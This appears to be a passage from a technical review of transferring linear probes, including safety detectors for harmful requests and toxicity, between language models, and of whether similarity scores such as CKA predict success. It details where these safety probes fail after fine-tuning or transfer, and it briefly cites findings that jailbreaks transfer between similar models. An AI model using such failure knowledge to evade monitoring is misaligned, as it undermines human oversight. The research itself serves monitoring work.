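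A simpler explanation may be that the transferred probes mostly detect which option the model favors. Such a probe finds the correct option when the model knows the answer and does no better than chance when the model is guessing. This would explain both the link to accuracy and the 1B probe's success on the 70B model. The high trivia scores would then mainly reflect how easy the model's choice is to detect, and would be weak evidence that models share a representation of truth. However, Llama-3.2-3B's native probe did well, so that model must hold information about the correct option that the transferred probes missed.

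Measuring accuracy on a new task requires labels, so accuracy isn't strictly a label-free predictor. But developers usually publish benchmark scores for new models, and an operator could use these instead without labeling any data.

### Transfer to unfamiliar models

Bakker and Louizos then kept their probes and choice of source fixed and tested the probes on models outside the original pools. Probes for the correct trivia option scored 0.902 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.936 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.944 on GPT-OSS-20B, all higher than the 0.896 average inside the pool. These models are mostly accurate, so such probes should do well on them if model accuracy matters.

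Safety probes were less reliable. On Toxic-chat they scored 0.876 on OLMo, 0.726 on Gemma and 0.669 on GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS score was only 0.062 below that of a native probe (0.731), while the Gemma score was 0.143 below (0.869). The BeaverTails results for these models are too noisy to interpret, since only 1.0% to 4.8% of replies were unsafe and one test set had none.

Transfer failed worst on mathematics with GPT-OSS, where transferred probes were close to guessing although native ones worked. Doubling the source data didn't help. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through a few of many subnetworks) in that test, which Bakker and Louizos mention as a possible cause. It also ran in a reasoning mode, so its first 128 tokens may have been a different kind of text from the other models' worked solutions. The trivia probes worked well on GPT-OSS, so a single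 score for its similarity to the source models couldn't have predicted both results.

### Family, size and direction

Model family and size were weak predictors of transfer on the safety tasks. Probes moved within a family averaged 0.849, and those moved between families averaged 0.808. A coarser split, Llama and Mistral versus Qwen, made almost no difference, and matching models by size made little difference either. With only six models, these comparisons could easily miss a moderate effect.

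The direction of transfer mattered more. Probes from Mistral averaged 0.664 on the other models, while the other models' probes averaged 0.844 on Mistral. On BeaverTails, moving a probe from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral gave 0.829, and moving one the other way gave 0.429. CKA, neighbor overlap and the other symmetric measures can't predict this difference because they give a pair of models the same score in both directions.

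### Anchor coverage and changes of data

An anchored representation might be less useful for inputs unlike any of the anchors. Bakker and Louizos tested this on two safety datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, by applying probes and anchors from each to the other. Even on the same model, AUROC fell by 17.3 points (on a scale of 100) from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and by 9.3 points in the reverse direction.

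Toxic-chat replies were also farther from their nearest BeaverTails anchor (1.209 radians on average, or about 69 degrees) than BeaverTails replies were from their nearest Toxic-chat anchor (1.182 radians, or about 68 degrees). The gap is in the expected direction but tiny, and distance was only moderately associated with performance across all the transfers.

Changing the anchors tests the effect of coverage more directly. In a variant that averaged each anchor's activations over the model's reply, drawing half the anchors from each dataset narrowed the gap between the two directions of transfer from 9.6 points to 1.9. This was partly because the easier direction got worse, and average performance barely changed. With calibrated transfer, the average fell from 0.750 to 0.704. Coverage seems to affect which transfers fail, but adding nearby anchors doesn't always help, and distance to the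 nearest anchor doesn't yet reliably predict failure.

More anchors didn't reliably help either. On two-option TruthfulQA, calibrated transfer scored 0.759 with 100 anchors and 0.727 with 400. Scores on the other trivia datasets changed little.

Anchored probes outperformed ordinary ones under some changes of data. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on competition mathematics and tested them on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems. On the model they were trained on, ordinary probes scored 0.630 and anchored probes scored 0.753. An anchored probe transferred to a new model scored 0.705 on GSM8K.

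Anchored probes that combined six layers also survived fine-tuning better than ordinary probes. After Bakker and Louizos trained Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 8.1 points on average, depending on the training method, while the six-layer anchored probes lost 0.1 to 1.2. Anchored probes that read one layer lost 6.5 to 13.0 points, more than the ordinary ones, so the protection probably came more from combining layers than from the anchors.

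### Recovering the anchors from their geometry

Hiding which anchor is which makes for a stricter test of shared geometry. Bakker and Louizos gave a matching program only two tables of distances among 600 anchors. Each table came from a different model, and the second was shuffled. The program first described each anchor by the spread of its distances to the others and paired anchors with similar descriptions. It then adjusted the pairing to make the two complete tables agree as closely as possible.

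This recovered the correct match for 20.7% of the anchors, compared with 0.16% for random pairings. Probes had an average AUROC of 0.790 with the recovered pairing, 0.832 with the true pairing and 0.548 with random pairings. The recovered pairing thus kept 87% of the true pairing's above-chance performance, although about four in five anchors were matched incorrectly. Presumably many of the wrong matches were to anchors with a similar meaning, which would give the probe nearly the same information.

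Recovery was much weaker between families. On Toxic-chat, the program identified 46.8% of anchors for pairs within a family and 5.3% for pairs from different families. With the true pairing, probes moved between families on this dataset scored 0.846, slightly above the 0.823 for probes moved within a family. With the recovered pairing, the score between families fell to 0.688. If the anchors are known, a probe can therefore be moved even between models that share too little geometry for a program to identify them.

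### A shared direction for each behavior

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) used a shared set of prompts, called anchors, to compare and combine directions from five models. They ran 300 anchors from 15 benchmarks through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they subtracted the average anchor activation from each anchor's activation, scaled the results to length 1 and stored them as the rows of a matrix Â. Multiplying Â by a direction v gives the direction's alignment with each anchor, so directions from all five models become lists of 300 numbers.

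Each direction was a difference of means for one of ten properties, including refusal (harmful versus benign requests), toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy. Excluding Gemma, two models' lists for the same property had an average cosine of 0.79. The average was only 0.19 between Gemma and the other models, and slightly negative for factual questions. Kim and Han chose each model's layer to make these cosines high, so 0.79 is a favorable estimate.

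Logistic detection probes trained on the anchor coordinates of four models and tested on the fifth had an average AUROC of 0.95 when the fifth was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, and 0.74 when it was Gemma. A classifier choosing among the ten properties was right 83% of the time on the first four targets and 16% of the time on Gemma, compared with 10% for random guessing. The choice of layers doesn't seem to have inflated the detection scores, because reading every model at five-eighths of its depth worked at least as well.

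The choice of datasets is a bigger concern. For four of the ten properties, the positive and negative examples came from different sources. The toxicity probe, for example, had to separate toxic online comments from news articles, which it could do by recognizing the type of text. Those four properties averaged about 0.98 on the non-Gemma targets, while the other six averaged about 0.92. The emotion probe, which had to separate angry from joyful texts in a single dataset, scored only 0.77. Kim and Han give no native detection scores, so retention is unknown.

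To steer a new model, they averaged the source models' lists into one list c and converted it back into a direction with the new model's own anchors:

v_new = Âᵀc

This is not an exact inverse. If the target is a perfectly rotated copy of a single source, the result is the rotated version of ÂᵀÂv, with Â from the source, rather than of v. The conversion therefore exaggerates whatever varies most among the anchors. For example, if the scaled anchors' squared values total 10 along one coordinate and 1 along another, the direction (1, 1) becomes (10, 1) before the rotation.

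On Mistral, the converted directions worked but were usually weaker than the model's own. Moving from strong negative to strong positive steering raised the share of safe replies to harmful requests by 22 percentage points with the converted direction, 31 with Mistral's own and 3 with a random one. For sentiment and emotion, the converted direction had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, the two had nearly equal effects, with rises of 43 and 44 points.

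Detection on Mistral still worked well with fewer anchors or a single source model. Cutting the anchors from 300 to 75 lowered AUROC only from 0.956 to 0.952, and a single source model gave 0.938 on average. Probes trained on Gemma alone scored 0.922 on Mistral and those trained on Llama alone scored 0.938, even though Gemma's directions had an average cosine of just 0.20 with Mistral's, compared with 0.74 for Llama's. The low cosine corresponded to a much worse ten-way classifier, which was right 47% of the time with Gemma as the source and 80% with Llama. An operator who screened sources by cosine would have correctly expected trouble moving probes into Gemma, but would also have rejected Gemma as a source of yes-or-no probes that worked nearly as well as Llama's.

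## Whether similarity scores predict which transfers succeed

A direct test of the hypothesis would measure similarity and probe retention for many pairs of models and check whether the two rise together. No published study appears to do this, though an older or obscure one may exist. Alpman and Altun measured retention for 30 ordered pairs but did not compare it with each pair's similarity. Sadeghi and Becker tested six ordered pairs drawn from three models, so a symmetric score such as CKA would take only three values. The existing evidence is less direct. Some of it covers only two pairs or reports only averages, and the most careful forecasts concern other kinds of transfer.

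### How much there is to predict

On some tasks, transfer success hardly differs between models, so there is little for a similarity score to predict. Alpman and Altun give results for each of their six target models. The table shows how much a typical mean-difference probe from another model family retained on the worst and best targets.

| Task | Worst target | Best target |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 98% | 101% |
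| XSTest | 96% | 98% |
| Math difficulty | 86% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA | 78% | 94% |

On harmful requests, all six targets fall within about three percentage points of each other, which leaves little variation for any predictor to explain. Results vary more on TruthfulQA, but neither the target's family nor its size explains the differences. The worst and best targets are both Qwen models. The larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one, but the larger Gemma model did worse than the smaller one (84% against 91%).

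Alpman and Altun also repeated their transfers at the layer halfway through each model. After the rotation, two models' activations for the same sentence had a typical cosine of 0.55 at half depth and 0.60 at the standard 60% depth. Between Qwen and Gemma models, retention on TruthfulQA was 59% at half depth and 86% at 60% depth, but retention on harmful requests barely changed, and on math difficulty it fell from 98% to 95%. Two depths can't establish a trend. The native truthfulness probe also improved with depth, so the TruthfulQA gain may come from the deeper layer representing truth more clearly rather than from the higher similarity.

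### One similar pair and one dissimilar pair

A newcomer to the field, working alone, ran a small experiment in 2026 that measured both similarity and probe transfer. It covered five pairs of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and measured similarity with debiased CKA on 10,000 texts. It used nine layers from each model, giving 81 layer combinations per pair.

| Pair | Highest CKA | Average CKA |
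|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2B and Qwen 1.5B | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Llama 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3B and Gemma 2B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3B and Pythia 2.8B | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The low scores were still well above chance, since none of 500 shuffles of the inputs scored as high. The 0.91 comes from the earliest layers, where two models that share a tokenizer may score high just because their word vectors are similar. But the two Llama models also scored 0.89 at their final layers.

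The experiment tested transfer on only two of the five pairs. Between the Llama models, a probe for whether a news story was about sports reached 97% accuracy, compared with 98.6% for a native probe. A sentiment probe reached about 75%, compared with 86%. Between Gemma and Qwen, the sports probe reached 71%, a toxicity probe reached 64%, and the sentiment probe was at chance.

The similar pair did transfer better, as hypothesized, but the two pairs also differ in family and tokenizer, and two data points aren't enough to separate these explanations. In the Gemma–Qwen transfer, the sports probe scored 71% with a map fitted on general text but 50% with a map fitted on the news stories themselves. The second map should have done better, so some of the failure may come from unreliable fitting.

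The result also contrasts sharply with Alpman and Altun's, whose probes kept most of their performance between families. Several things differ between the experiments:

| | Small models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1–3 billion | 4–12 billion |
| Pairs tested for transfer | 2 | 30 ordered |
| Main map | low-rank or ridge | rotation |
| Probe | logistic | mean-difference or logistic |
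| Layers | for Gemma and Qwen, the pair with the highest CKA | 60% of the way through both |
| Anchors | 10,000 general texts | 600 reading-comprehension sentences |
| Score | accuracy | AUROC |

The choice of map and probe probably explains only part of the contrast. When Alpman and Altun combined a ridge map with logistic probes, the typical AUROC over their four main tasks was still 0.81. Sadeghi and Becker's probes also transferred well between model families through ridge maps. The number of anchors can't explain the contrast, since the small-model experiment had far more.

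How the transferred probe is scored could matter a good deal. Accuracy depends on the probe's decision threshold, and a small constant error in the map can push nearly every input to one side of that threshold. A probe that ranks inputs well can then have an accuracy of 50%. Such a shift doesn't affect AUROC.

The remaining possible explanation is the models themselves. Larger and newer models may be more alike across families, in which case both results would fit the hypothesis. Murphy and Brostow found an average debiased CKA of 0.76 for late-layer activations of models from different families, far above 0.2, although their inputs were snippets ending in chosen words. If Alpman and Altun's pairs have a CKA of about 0.2, their high retention would be strong evidence against using CKA to predict transfer. Computing those scores would be an easy way to check.

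### High CKA with little transfer

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured similarity and probe transfer on many more pairs of models, and their averages seem to count against the hypothesis that one predicts the other. They ran 14 models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They trained probes on each model to predict whether that model would answer a problem correctly, then tested the probes on the other models. Average accuracy was 66%, only about three percentage points above the 62.9% achieved by always guessing each target model's more common outcome. Yet the average CKA between models was between 0.83 and 0.90, depending on how hard the problems were.

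The weak transfer is difficult to interpret. The models have activations of different widths, but Usama and Chang describe no map between them, so it is unclear how they applied a probe from one model to another. If they handled the mismatch crudely, we could learn little from the result about how well a fitted map would work. The labels also depend on the target model, as they did for sycophancy. The models' own accuracy ranged from 24.5% to 70.9%, so accuracy is a poor measure of the probes. A probe from a model that is usually right will tend to predict too many correct answers for one that is usually wrong, even if the probe ranks the problems well.

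The high CKA is doubtful too. Usama and Chang center the activations and use the ordinary linear formula, and they describe no debiasing. Their hardest group has 201 problems and their easiest has 224. With so few inputs, two unrelated models of width 4,096 would score about 0.95 if their activations varied equally in all directions, which is higher than either group's real score. The bias for real activations is smaller, but it could still be large. A group of five problems, which every model solved, scored 0.912, but plain CKA on five inputs is high for almost any two wide models.

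One of their main findings is that models are more alike on problems that most of them fail (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most of them solve (0.830). The two groups are nearly the same size, so CKA's bias should be similar in both unless activations are more evenly spread on hard problems. Neighbor overlap, which has a chance level of only about 0.02, gave the same order (0.645 and 0.584). The order is therefore probably real, even if the CKA values themselves aren't informative. In mathematics the order reversed, and models were more alike on the easy problems.

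On three of the four kinds of problem, similarity was highest where the models did worst, though on common sense the difference was negligible. In Bakker and Louizos's trivia tests, probes transferred best to models that answered accurately. Similarity scores and the target model's accuracy could therefore lead to opposite forecasts of how well a probe for correct answers will transfer.

Usama and Chang also compared trained networks with untrained ones, whose weights are random. On all 800 problems, CKA averaged 0.864 between untrained networks and 0.612 between trained ones. Bias could explain much of the untrained score, since unrelated models of width 4,096 would score about 0.84 with 800 evenly spread inputs. But neighbor overlap, which has a chance level below 0.01, was also higher for untrained networks (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). Random networks seem to preserve similarities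 already present in the text, such as shared wording, and training then makes the models less similar. A high score can therefore mean that two models haven't changed their inputs much, which doesn't help a probe for a property that training has to create.

Layer choice had an even larger effect. CKA was 0.875 in layers before a probe could predict correctness and 0.274 in layers after that point. The size of this drop is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. If the drop is anywhere near 0.6, a score computed on early layers would be a poor predictor of transfer for a probe trained on later ones.

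Usama and Chang report that transfer beat the 62.9% baseline for 78 of their 91 pairs, but not whether those 78 were the more similar ones. They had enough data for at least a rough test of whether similarity predicts which transfers succeed.

### The shared part of the geometry

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, took a different approach and split what models have in common from what is particular to each. The comparison uses the models' predicted probabilities for the next token instead of their activations. For two contexts, let pₐ and qₐ be the probabilities that one model gives to token a. The distance between the contexts is, up to a constant,

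distance = arccos( Σ √(pₐqₐ) )

This distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and largest if they have no tokens in common. Each distance is measured within one model, so two models with different vocabularies can still be compared by whether they put the same contexts close together. Across ten models of up to 7 billion parameters, including some that aren't transformers, the average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for predictions and 0.62 for middle-layer activations.

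Picozzi then averaged the models' ranked distances to get a shared geometry, and treated each model's deviation from the average as its own part. A linear probe sorted contexts into eight categories of meaning:

| What the probe read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model it was trained on | 72% |
| Another model | 66% |
| The shared part | 70% |
| Another model's own part | below chance |
| Random guessing | 12.5% |

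Nearly all the information that transferred was in the shared part. This suggests that probes transfer to the extent that they rely on geometry the models share, which supports the mechanism behind the hypothesis.

But some of the contrast follows from the definitions. The shared part is an average over models, so differences between models don't affect a probe that reads it. The 70% is mainly evidence that the average preserves the categories. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so when one model's distance is above average, at least one other model's must be below. This makes the models' own parts slightly negatively correlated, which may be why transfer through them was worse than guessing.

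The experiment doesn't show whether the more similar pairs transferred better. It also concerns the geometry of outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models with similar outputs can have quite different activations. Categories of meaning are closely tied to which words are likely to come next, so a property with less influence on the next word could behave differently.

### Neighbor overlap against CKA

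The strongest evidence that a similarity score can predict success across many pairs of models comes from outside probing. In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) tried to predict which pairs are worth combining. They tested cross-modal alignment, which trains a small adapter so that a vision model and a language model give matching vectors to a picture and its caption. They also tested model merging, which averages the weights of two fine-tuned copies of the same model.

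The COMPASS score is the product of two numbers, ease and ceiling. Ease is the pair's neighbor overlap before the models are combined. Ceiling estimates how much agreement the models' training methods allow. For alignment, it is the vision model's average overlap with a set of language models.

The argument for a ceiling is short. Treat an input's ten nearest neighbors as a probability distribution, with 1/10 on each. Two models that share three neighbors then have distributions that differ by 0.7 in total variation distance, which is just 1 minus the overlap. Suppose the two training methods aim at neighbor distributions that differ by γ, and the models are still at distances a and b from those aims. By the triangle inequality,

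1 − overlap ≥ γ − a − b

More training can shrink a and b but not γ, so, ignoring a small smoothing term, the overlap can't exceed 1 − γ.

For alignment, success was how often the model ranked a correct caption first for a picture, on two datasets. For merging, it was the share of accuracy that the merged model kept. The table shows the absolute value of each score's correlation with success.

| Score | Alignment, Flickr30k | Alignment, COCO | Merging |
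|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor overlap (ease) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Ceiling | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| COMPASS | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

CKA did worst in every column, and it trailed neighbor overlap by the most for merging.

Gröger and colleagues also ran some of the checks that probe studies lack. Within each of six families of vision models, overlap still tracked success across the language models, with a median rank correlation of 0.80, so the score carried information beyond the vision model's family. Predictors trained on facts about the models and the results of completed runs could also do well, but they did worse on families they hadn't seen.

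The same ranking of measures may not hold for probes. Matching a picture to its caption is a nearest-neighbor problem, so neighbor overlap has a natural advantage there. A linear probe ranks all inputs along one direction, and that ranking may depend on larger distances between inputs. CKA is closer to the probing task in one respect, because it measures how well mean-difference probes on two models agree, averaged over random labels.

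The ceiling would probably add little to a forecast for probes, because nearly all language models learn by predicting the next token and so should have similar ceilings. Its definition also changes with the application. For alignment, a vision model has a high ceiling if its neighbors resemble those of language models, but for merging, a model has a higher ceiling if its neighbors differ from those of models trained by other methods. The theory gives no basis for choosing between these definitions for probes.

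In the same study, across 42 pairs of language model families, the overlap between randomly initialized networks correlated at 0.91 with the overlap between the trained ones. Most of the differences in similarity among these pairs could therefore be predicted from the networks' design before training, which complicates the use of similarity as evidence of what models have learned. If that holds for the models in a probe experiment, an operator might learn little more from a similarity score than from a description of the architecture.

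*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that adversarial prompts that break one model's safety training transfer better to models with more similar representations, which fits the general pattern.

A similarity score may correlate strongly with transfer and still add nothing to a simpler measurement. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 48 fine-tuning runs of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CKA correlated almost perfectly with how much of their earlier ability the runs kept, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The distance that the model's output vectors had moved did nearly as well, at −0.92. The runs covered only 16 distinct configurations, too few to separate CKA from that distance or from the size of the change in the weights. Among runs that were about equally good on satellite images, choosing by CKA gave a run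 that kept 50% of its earlier ability, choosing by distance gave one that kept 57%, and a random choice would have averaged 41%.

### Probes after a model update

Probes can fail on an updated version of the model they were trained on, even though the two versions are about as similar as two different models can be. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the frozen probes after 12 kinds of update to the models. Some updates were quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory. The others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training run.

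| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost 0.05 or more | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantization | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to leave the model's behavior unchanged, and it left the probes mostly intact. How much performance the probes lost also depended heavily on what they detected. Across the same updates, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for distinguishing unsafe prompts from similar safe ones.

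A single similarity score for the original and updated models gives the same prediction for all four probes, but their failure rates differ sevenfold. A useful forecast would also need information about the probe.

Duan's own forecasts used such information. The simplest version relied only on the model, layer, type of probe and type of update, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.669 with the actual losses. Adding the probe's performance on the original model and the margins by which it cleared certain thresholds raised the correlation to 0.681. Then adding measurements of the probe and the original activations, such as the size of the probe's weights, the distance between the class means and the spread of each class around its mean, raised it to 0.703. These measurements helped more than the probe's performance and margins, but most of the predictive power came from the basic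 information in the simplest version.

The forecasts were least successful for an unseen model, the case closest to moving a probe to a new model. The study had two models, so this test meant learning from one and predicting for the other. The forecasts clearly beat the best table of group averages for unseen kinds of update, but for an unseen model their rank correlation was higher by just 0.026. They were still useful for deciding which probes to recheck first. An operator who could retest only 30% of the probes would have caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures by using the forecasts than by using simpler methods.

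Duan repaired the probes by running unlabeled prompts through the original and updated models, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the frozen probe to the result. This is the same idea as moving a probe between separately trained models. Of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair, and the map repaired the other 111. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. But the probes for personal information, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, from an original 0.855. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models' activations correctly.

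Fine-tuning had therefore moved the information without destroying it. CKA and neighbor overlap ignore rotations, so they could stay high even when a frozen probe fails. At best, they could predict whether the repair will work. To predict whether a probe will fail without repair, an operator would need a measure that compares the activations coordinate by coordinate, such as the average distance an input's activation has moved. Both kinds of measure need only unlabeled text, but Duan tested neither as a predictor.

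### What a sound test needs

The number of models matters more than the number of pairs, because each model appears in several pairs. Suppose six models form 15 pairs, and one model is unlike the rest. The five pairs that include it have a similarity of 0.2 and a retention of 70%, and the other ten have a similarity of 0.8 and a retention of 95%. The correlation across all 15 pairs is 1, but only because that one model differs from the others. Gemma was close to being such an outlier in Kim and Han's study.

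The usual significance test would not detect the problem. It shuffles the 15 retention values at random, and they would match the similarity scores this well in only one of 3,003 shuffles on average, which looks like overwhelming evidence. The test should shuffle the model names instead, so that all the pairs involving one model move together. The perfect match then recurs whenever the unusual model keeps its place, which happens in one of six shuffles on average.

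Real results can change in the same way. On TruthfulQA, Alpman and Altun's transferred mean-difference probes typically beat logistic ones by 0.038. The 95% confidence interval was 0.020 to 0.041 when they resampled pairs. When they resampled whole models, as sources and as targets, it widened to −0.025 to 0.074, which includes zero.

To check whether similarity adds to simpler predictors, a regression could take this form for a probe moved from model i to model j:

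retention(i→j) = source effect(i) + target effect(j) + β₁ · same family + β₂ · size difference + β₃ · similarity(i, j) + error

The source effect accounts for models whose probes transfer well everywhere, and the target effect accounts for models that other models' probes transfer well to. The question is whether β₃ is clearly above zero. The target effect is unknown for a model that wasn't in the data as a target, so the forecast would have to use the model's size and published accuracy instead. Accuracy matters more than size, because it closely followed incoming transfer in the trivia tests.

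*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained mean-difference probes to detect grammatical sentences on one dataset and tested them on others, producing a 40 × 40 table of accuracies for each model. A regression then predicted accuracy from how similar two datasets were in sentence length, vocabulary and representation, with a separate baseline for each model. Representational similarity had a significant effect alongside the other two. Using pairs of models instead of pairs of datasets would give the missing test of whether similarity between models predicts transfer.

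Six models are too few to test whether similarity scores predict transfer. They give 15 values of a symmetric score, one per pair, and fitting a separate baseline for each model leaves only nine independent comparisons. Twenty models would leave 170. Transfer can work better in one direction than the other, so the test should also include at least one measure that depends on direction, such as how accurately a linear map predicts the source's activations from the target's.

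The models should include several from each family, with similarities that vary within families as well as between them. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports such variation in CKA scores for 23 language models from eight families. Models from the same family tended to be more alike, but the lowest score, 0.106, was between two sizes of Gemma 3. Scores from encyclopedia text and from math problems also agreed less well than scores from other inputs, so researchers should choose the text before seeing the transfer results. They should also choose the layers in advance, using the ones the probe reads.

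The test should also cover a range of tasks, including some on which transfer fails. A test on harmful requests alone would find no relationship between similarity and transfer because almost every probe succeeds. Each probe should be trained several times because random variation in retention hides any link with similarity. When Bakker and Louizos copied raw probes from Llama to Mistral to predict the model's own safety judgments, the standard error over three runs was 13 to 14 points on a 100-point scale.

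Finally, the forecast has to work on models and families not used to fit it, and to beat a forecast made without the similarity score. Testing this takes relatively little compute. Each of twenty models needs to process the texts only once, and the 380 transfers between them are then matrix arithmetic on stored activations.

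## Why a closer overall match can carry a probe worse

Alpman and Altun tried five alternatives to the rotation that maps one model's activations onto another's. All five fit held-out anchors better than the rotation did but transferred probes less well. How well a map fits neutral text is itself a measure of how similar two models are, so this result is a reason for caution about any forecast of transfer based on overall similarity.

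### Better fit, lower AUROC

The alternatives, which included ridge regression, had more freedom than a rotation. A whitened rotation rescales activations so that all directions vary about equally, then rotates them. Kernel ridge regression and neural networks can fit nonlinear maps, and one of the networks only added a correction to the rotation. Each map translated the target model's activations into the source model's space, where the unchanged source probe scored them.

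In the table, fit is the average cosine similarity between translated and actual activations on held-out anchors. AUROC is the typical value for mean-difference probes across the four main tasks and all 30 pairs.

| Map | Fit, 600 anchors | AUROC | Fit, 20,000 anchors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.60 | 0.878 | 0.65 | 0.891 |
| Whitened rotation | 0.68 | 0.851 | not tested | not tested |
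| Ridge | 0.71 | 0.846 | 0.80 | 0.870 |
| Rotation plus neural network | 0.66 | 0.853 | 0.77 | 0.868 |
| Neural network alone | 0.67 | 0.812 | 0.79 | 0.849 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.71 | 0.827 | 0.81 | 0.875 |

The two halves of the table come from separate runs, so the rotation's score with 600 anchors differs slightly from the 0.882 in the scaling experiment. With 600 anchors, the rotation still beat each alternative when Alpman and Altun resampled whole models. The gap between the rotation and ridge was widest on TruthfulQA (0.81 against 0.74) and narrowest on harmful requests (0.98 against 0.97). Logistic probes also did best with the rotation, although kernel ridge almost tied with it at 600 anchors.

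This doesn't refute the idea that more similar pairs transfer better, because the table compares different maps for the same pairs of models, not different pairs. When the map stayed the same and only the number of anchors grew, fit improved and AUROC rose or stayed level. Fit can therefore be used to compare pairs only if the same kind of map produced every score.

### What the extra fit costs

Some of the difference in fit is harmless. Suppose a direction in one model and its counterpart in the other both have variance σ², and their values correlate at r. A rotation predicts the counterpart at full size, which leaves an average squared error of 2(1 − r)σ². Multiplying the prediction by r reduces the error to (1 − r²)σ². At r = 0.5, the error falls from σ² to 0.75σ², so a map can fit better just by making smaller predictions.

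Shrinking all the activations by the same factor doesn't affect a probe, because its scores stay in the same order. When Alpman and Altun added such a factor to the rotation, AUROC didn't change, but the variance explained at 20,000 anchors rose from 23% to 41%, compared with 66% for ridge regression.

The trouble starts when a map shrinks some directions more than others. If the anchors have variance v along a direction, ridge regression multiplies the map's response to it by

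v / (v + α)

where α is the penalty per anchor. Directions with little variance shrink the most.

A formula for AUROC shows what this does to a probe. Sadeghi and Becker use it for the case where scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread:

AUROC = Φ( w · Δμ / √(2 wᵀΣw) )

Here Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ is the covariance within each class, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The numerator is the difference between the classes' average scores, and wᵀΣw is the variance of the scores within a class. The 2 appears because AUROC compares the scores of two random inputs, one from each class, and the variances of those scores add.

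Now suppose two identical models have two features, topic and harmfulness. On the anchors, topic has variance 100 and harmfulness variance 1. Each class has these same variances, and the class means differ only on harmfulness, by 2. A source probe with weights (0.1, 1) has an AUROC of Φ(2/√(2 × 2)) = Φ(1), or 0.84.

A ridge map with α = 9 multiplies the first weight by 100/109 and the second by 1/10, which gives (0.092, 0.1). The probe's score now depends mostly on the topic. Its AUROC is Φ(0.2/√(2 × 0.85)) = Φ(0.15), or 0.56, even though the map explains 98.5% of the anchors' variance. A rotation would have kept the AUROC at 0.84.

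Measurements on real models look much like this. With 20,000 anchors, the top quarter of directions by variance held 97.3% of the variance in the SQuAD text. Ridge multiplied those directions by 0.88 on average and the bottom quarter by 0.12. The lower three quarters barely affect the fit, but they held about 20% of the native TruthfulQA probe's squared weights and about 40% of the native math probe's.

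### How good is the explanation?

Alpman and Altun support this explanation with two further measurements. The first is the cosine between the transferred probe and the target's own mean difference, which was 0.43 for the rotation at 20,000 anchors and between 0.07 and 0.14 for the other maps. However, the cosine doesn't track performance very closely. Between 600 and 20,000 anchors, ridge's cosine fell from 0.12 to 0.09 while its AUROC rose from 0.848 to 0.871.

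The second is the ratio of class separation to spread on the test data. It was highest for the rotation and ranked all the maps in the same order as AUROC. But by the formula above, this ratio nearly determines AUROC, so it is mostly the same result in another form.

Changing the anchors is a better test of whether shrinkage is the problem, because shrinkage should matter less when the anchors vary along the directions the task uses. Fitting a target probe to the source probe's scores is also ridge regression, and it did worse than the rotation with SQuAD anchors but not with text from the tasks' own domains. With a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages, the gap was 0.013, between the other two.

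Another experiment removed the weak directions, keeping only the part of each logistic probe that lay in the anchors' leading directions. AUROC fell by 0.091 on XSTest and 0.121 on math difficulty, as expected if the weak directions carry signal. On TruthfulQA it rose by 0.066, so the discarded part was harmful on balance there.

Shrinkage is a less convincing explanation for the whitened rotation. Whitening enlarges the weak directions so that all directions vary equally, and the probes probably fail because they pick up too much noise from those weak directions.

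### Rotations don't always win

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found a similar trade-off when mapping between language models that were each trained on a single language. More flexible maps reconstructed the other model's activations with less error, but a rotation matched sentences to their translations better. They attribute this to the rotation preserving angles, which the matching depends on.

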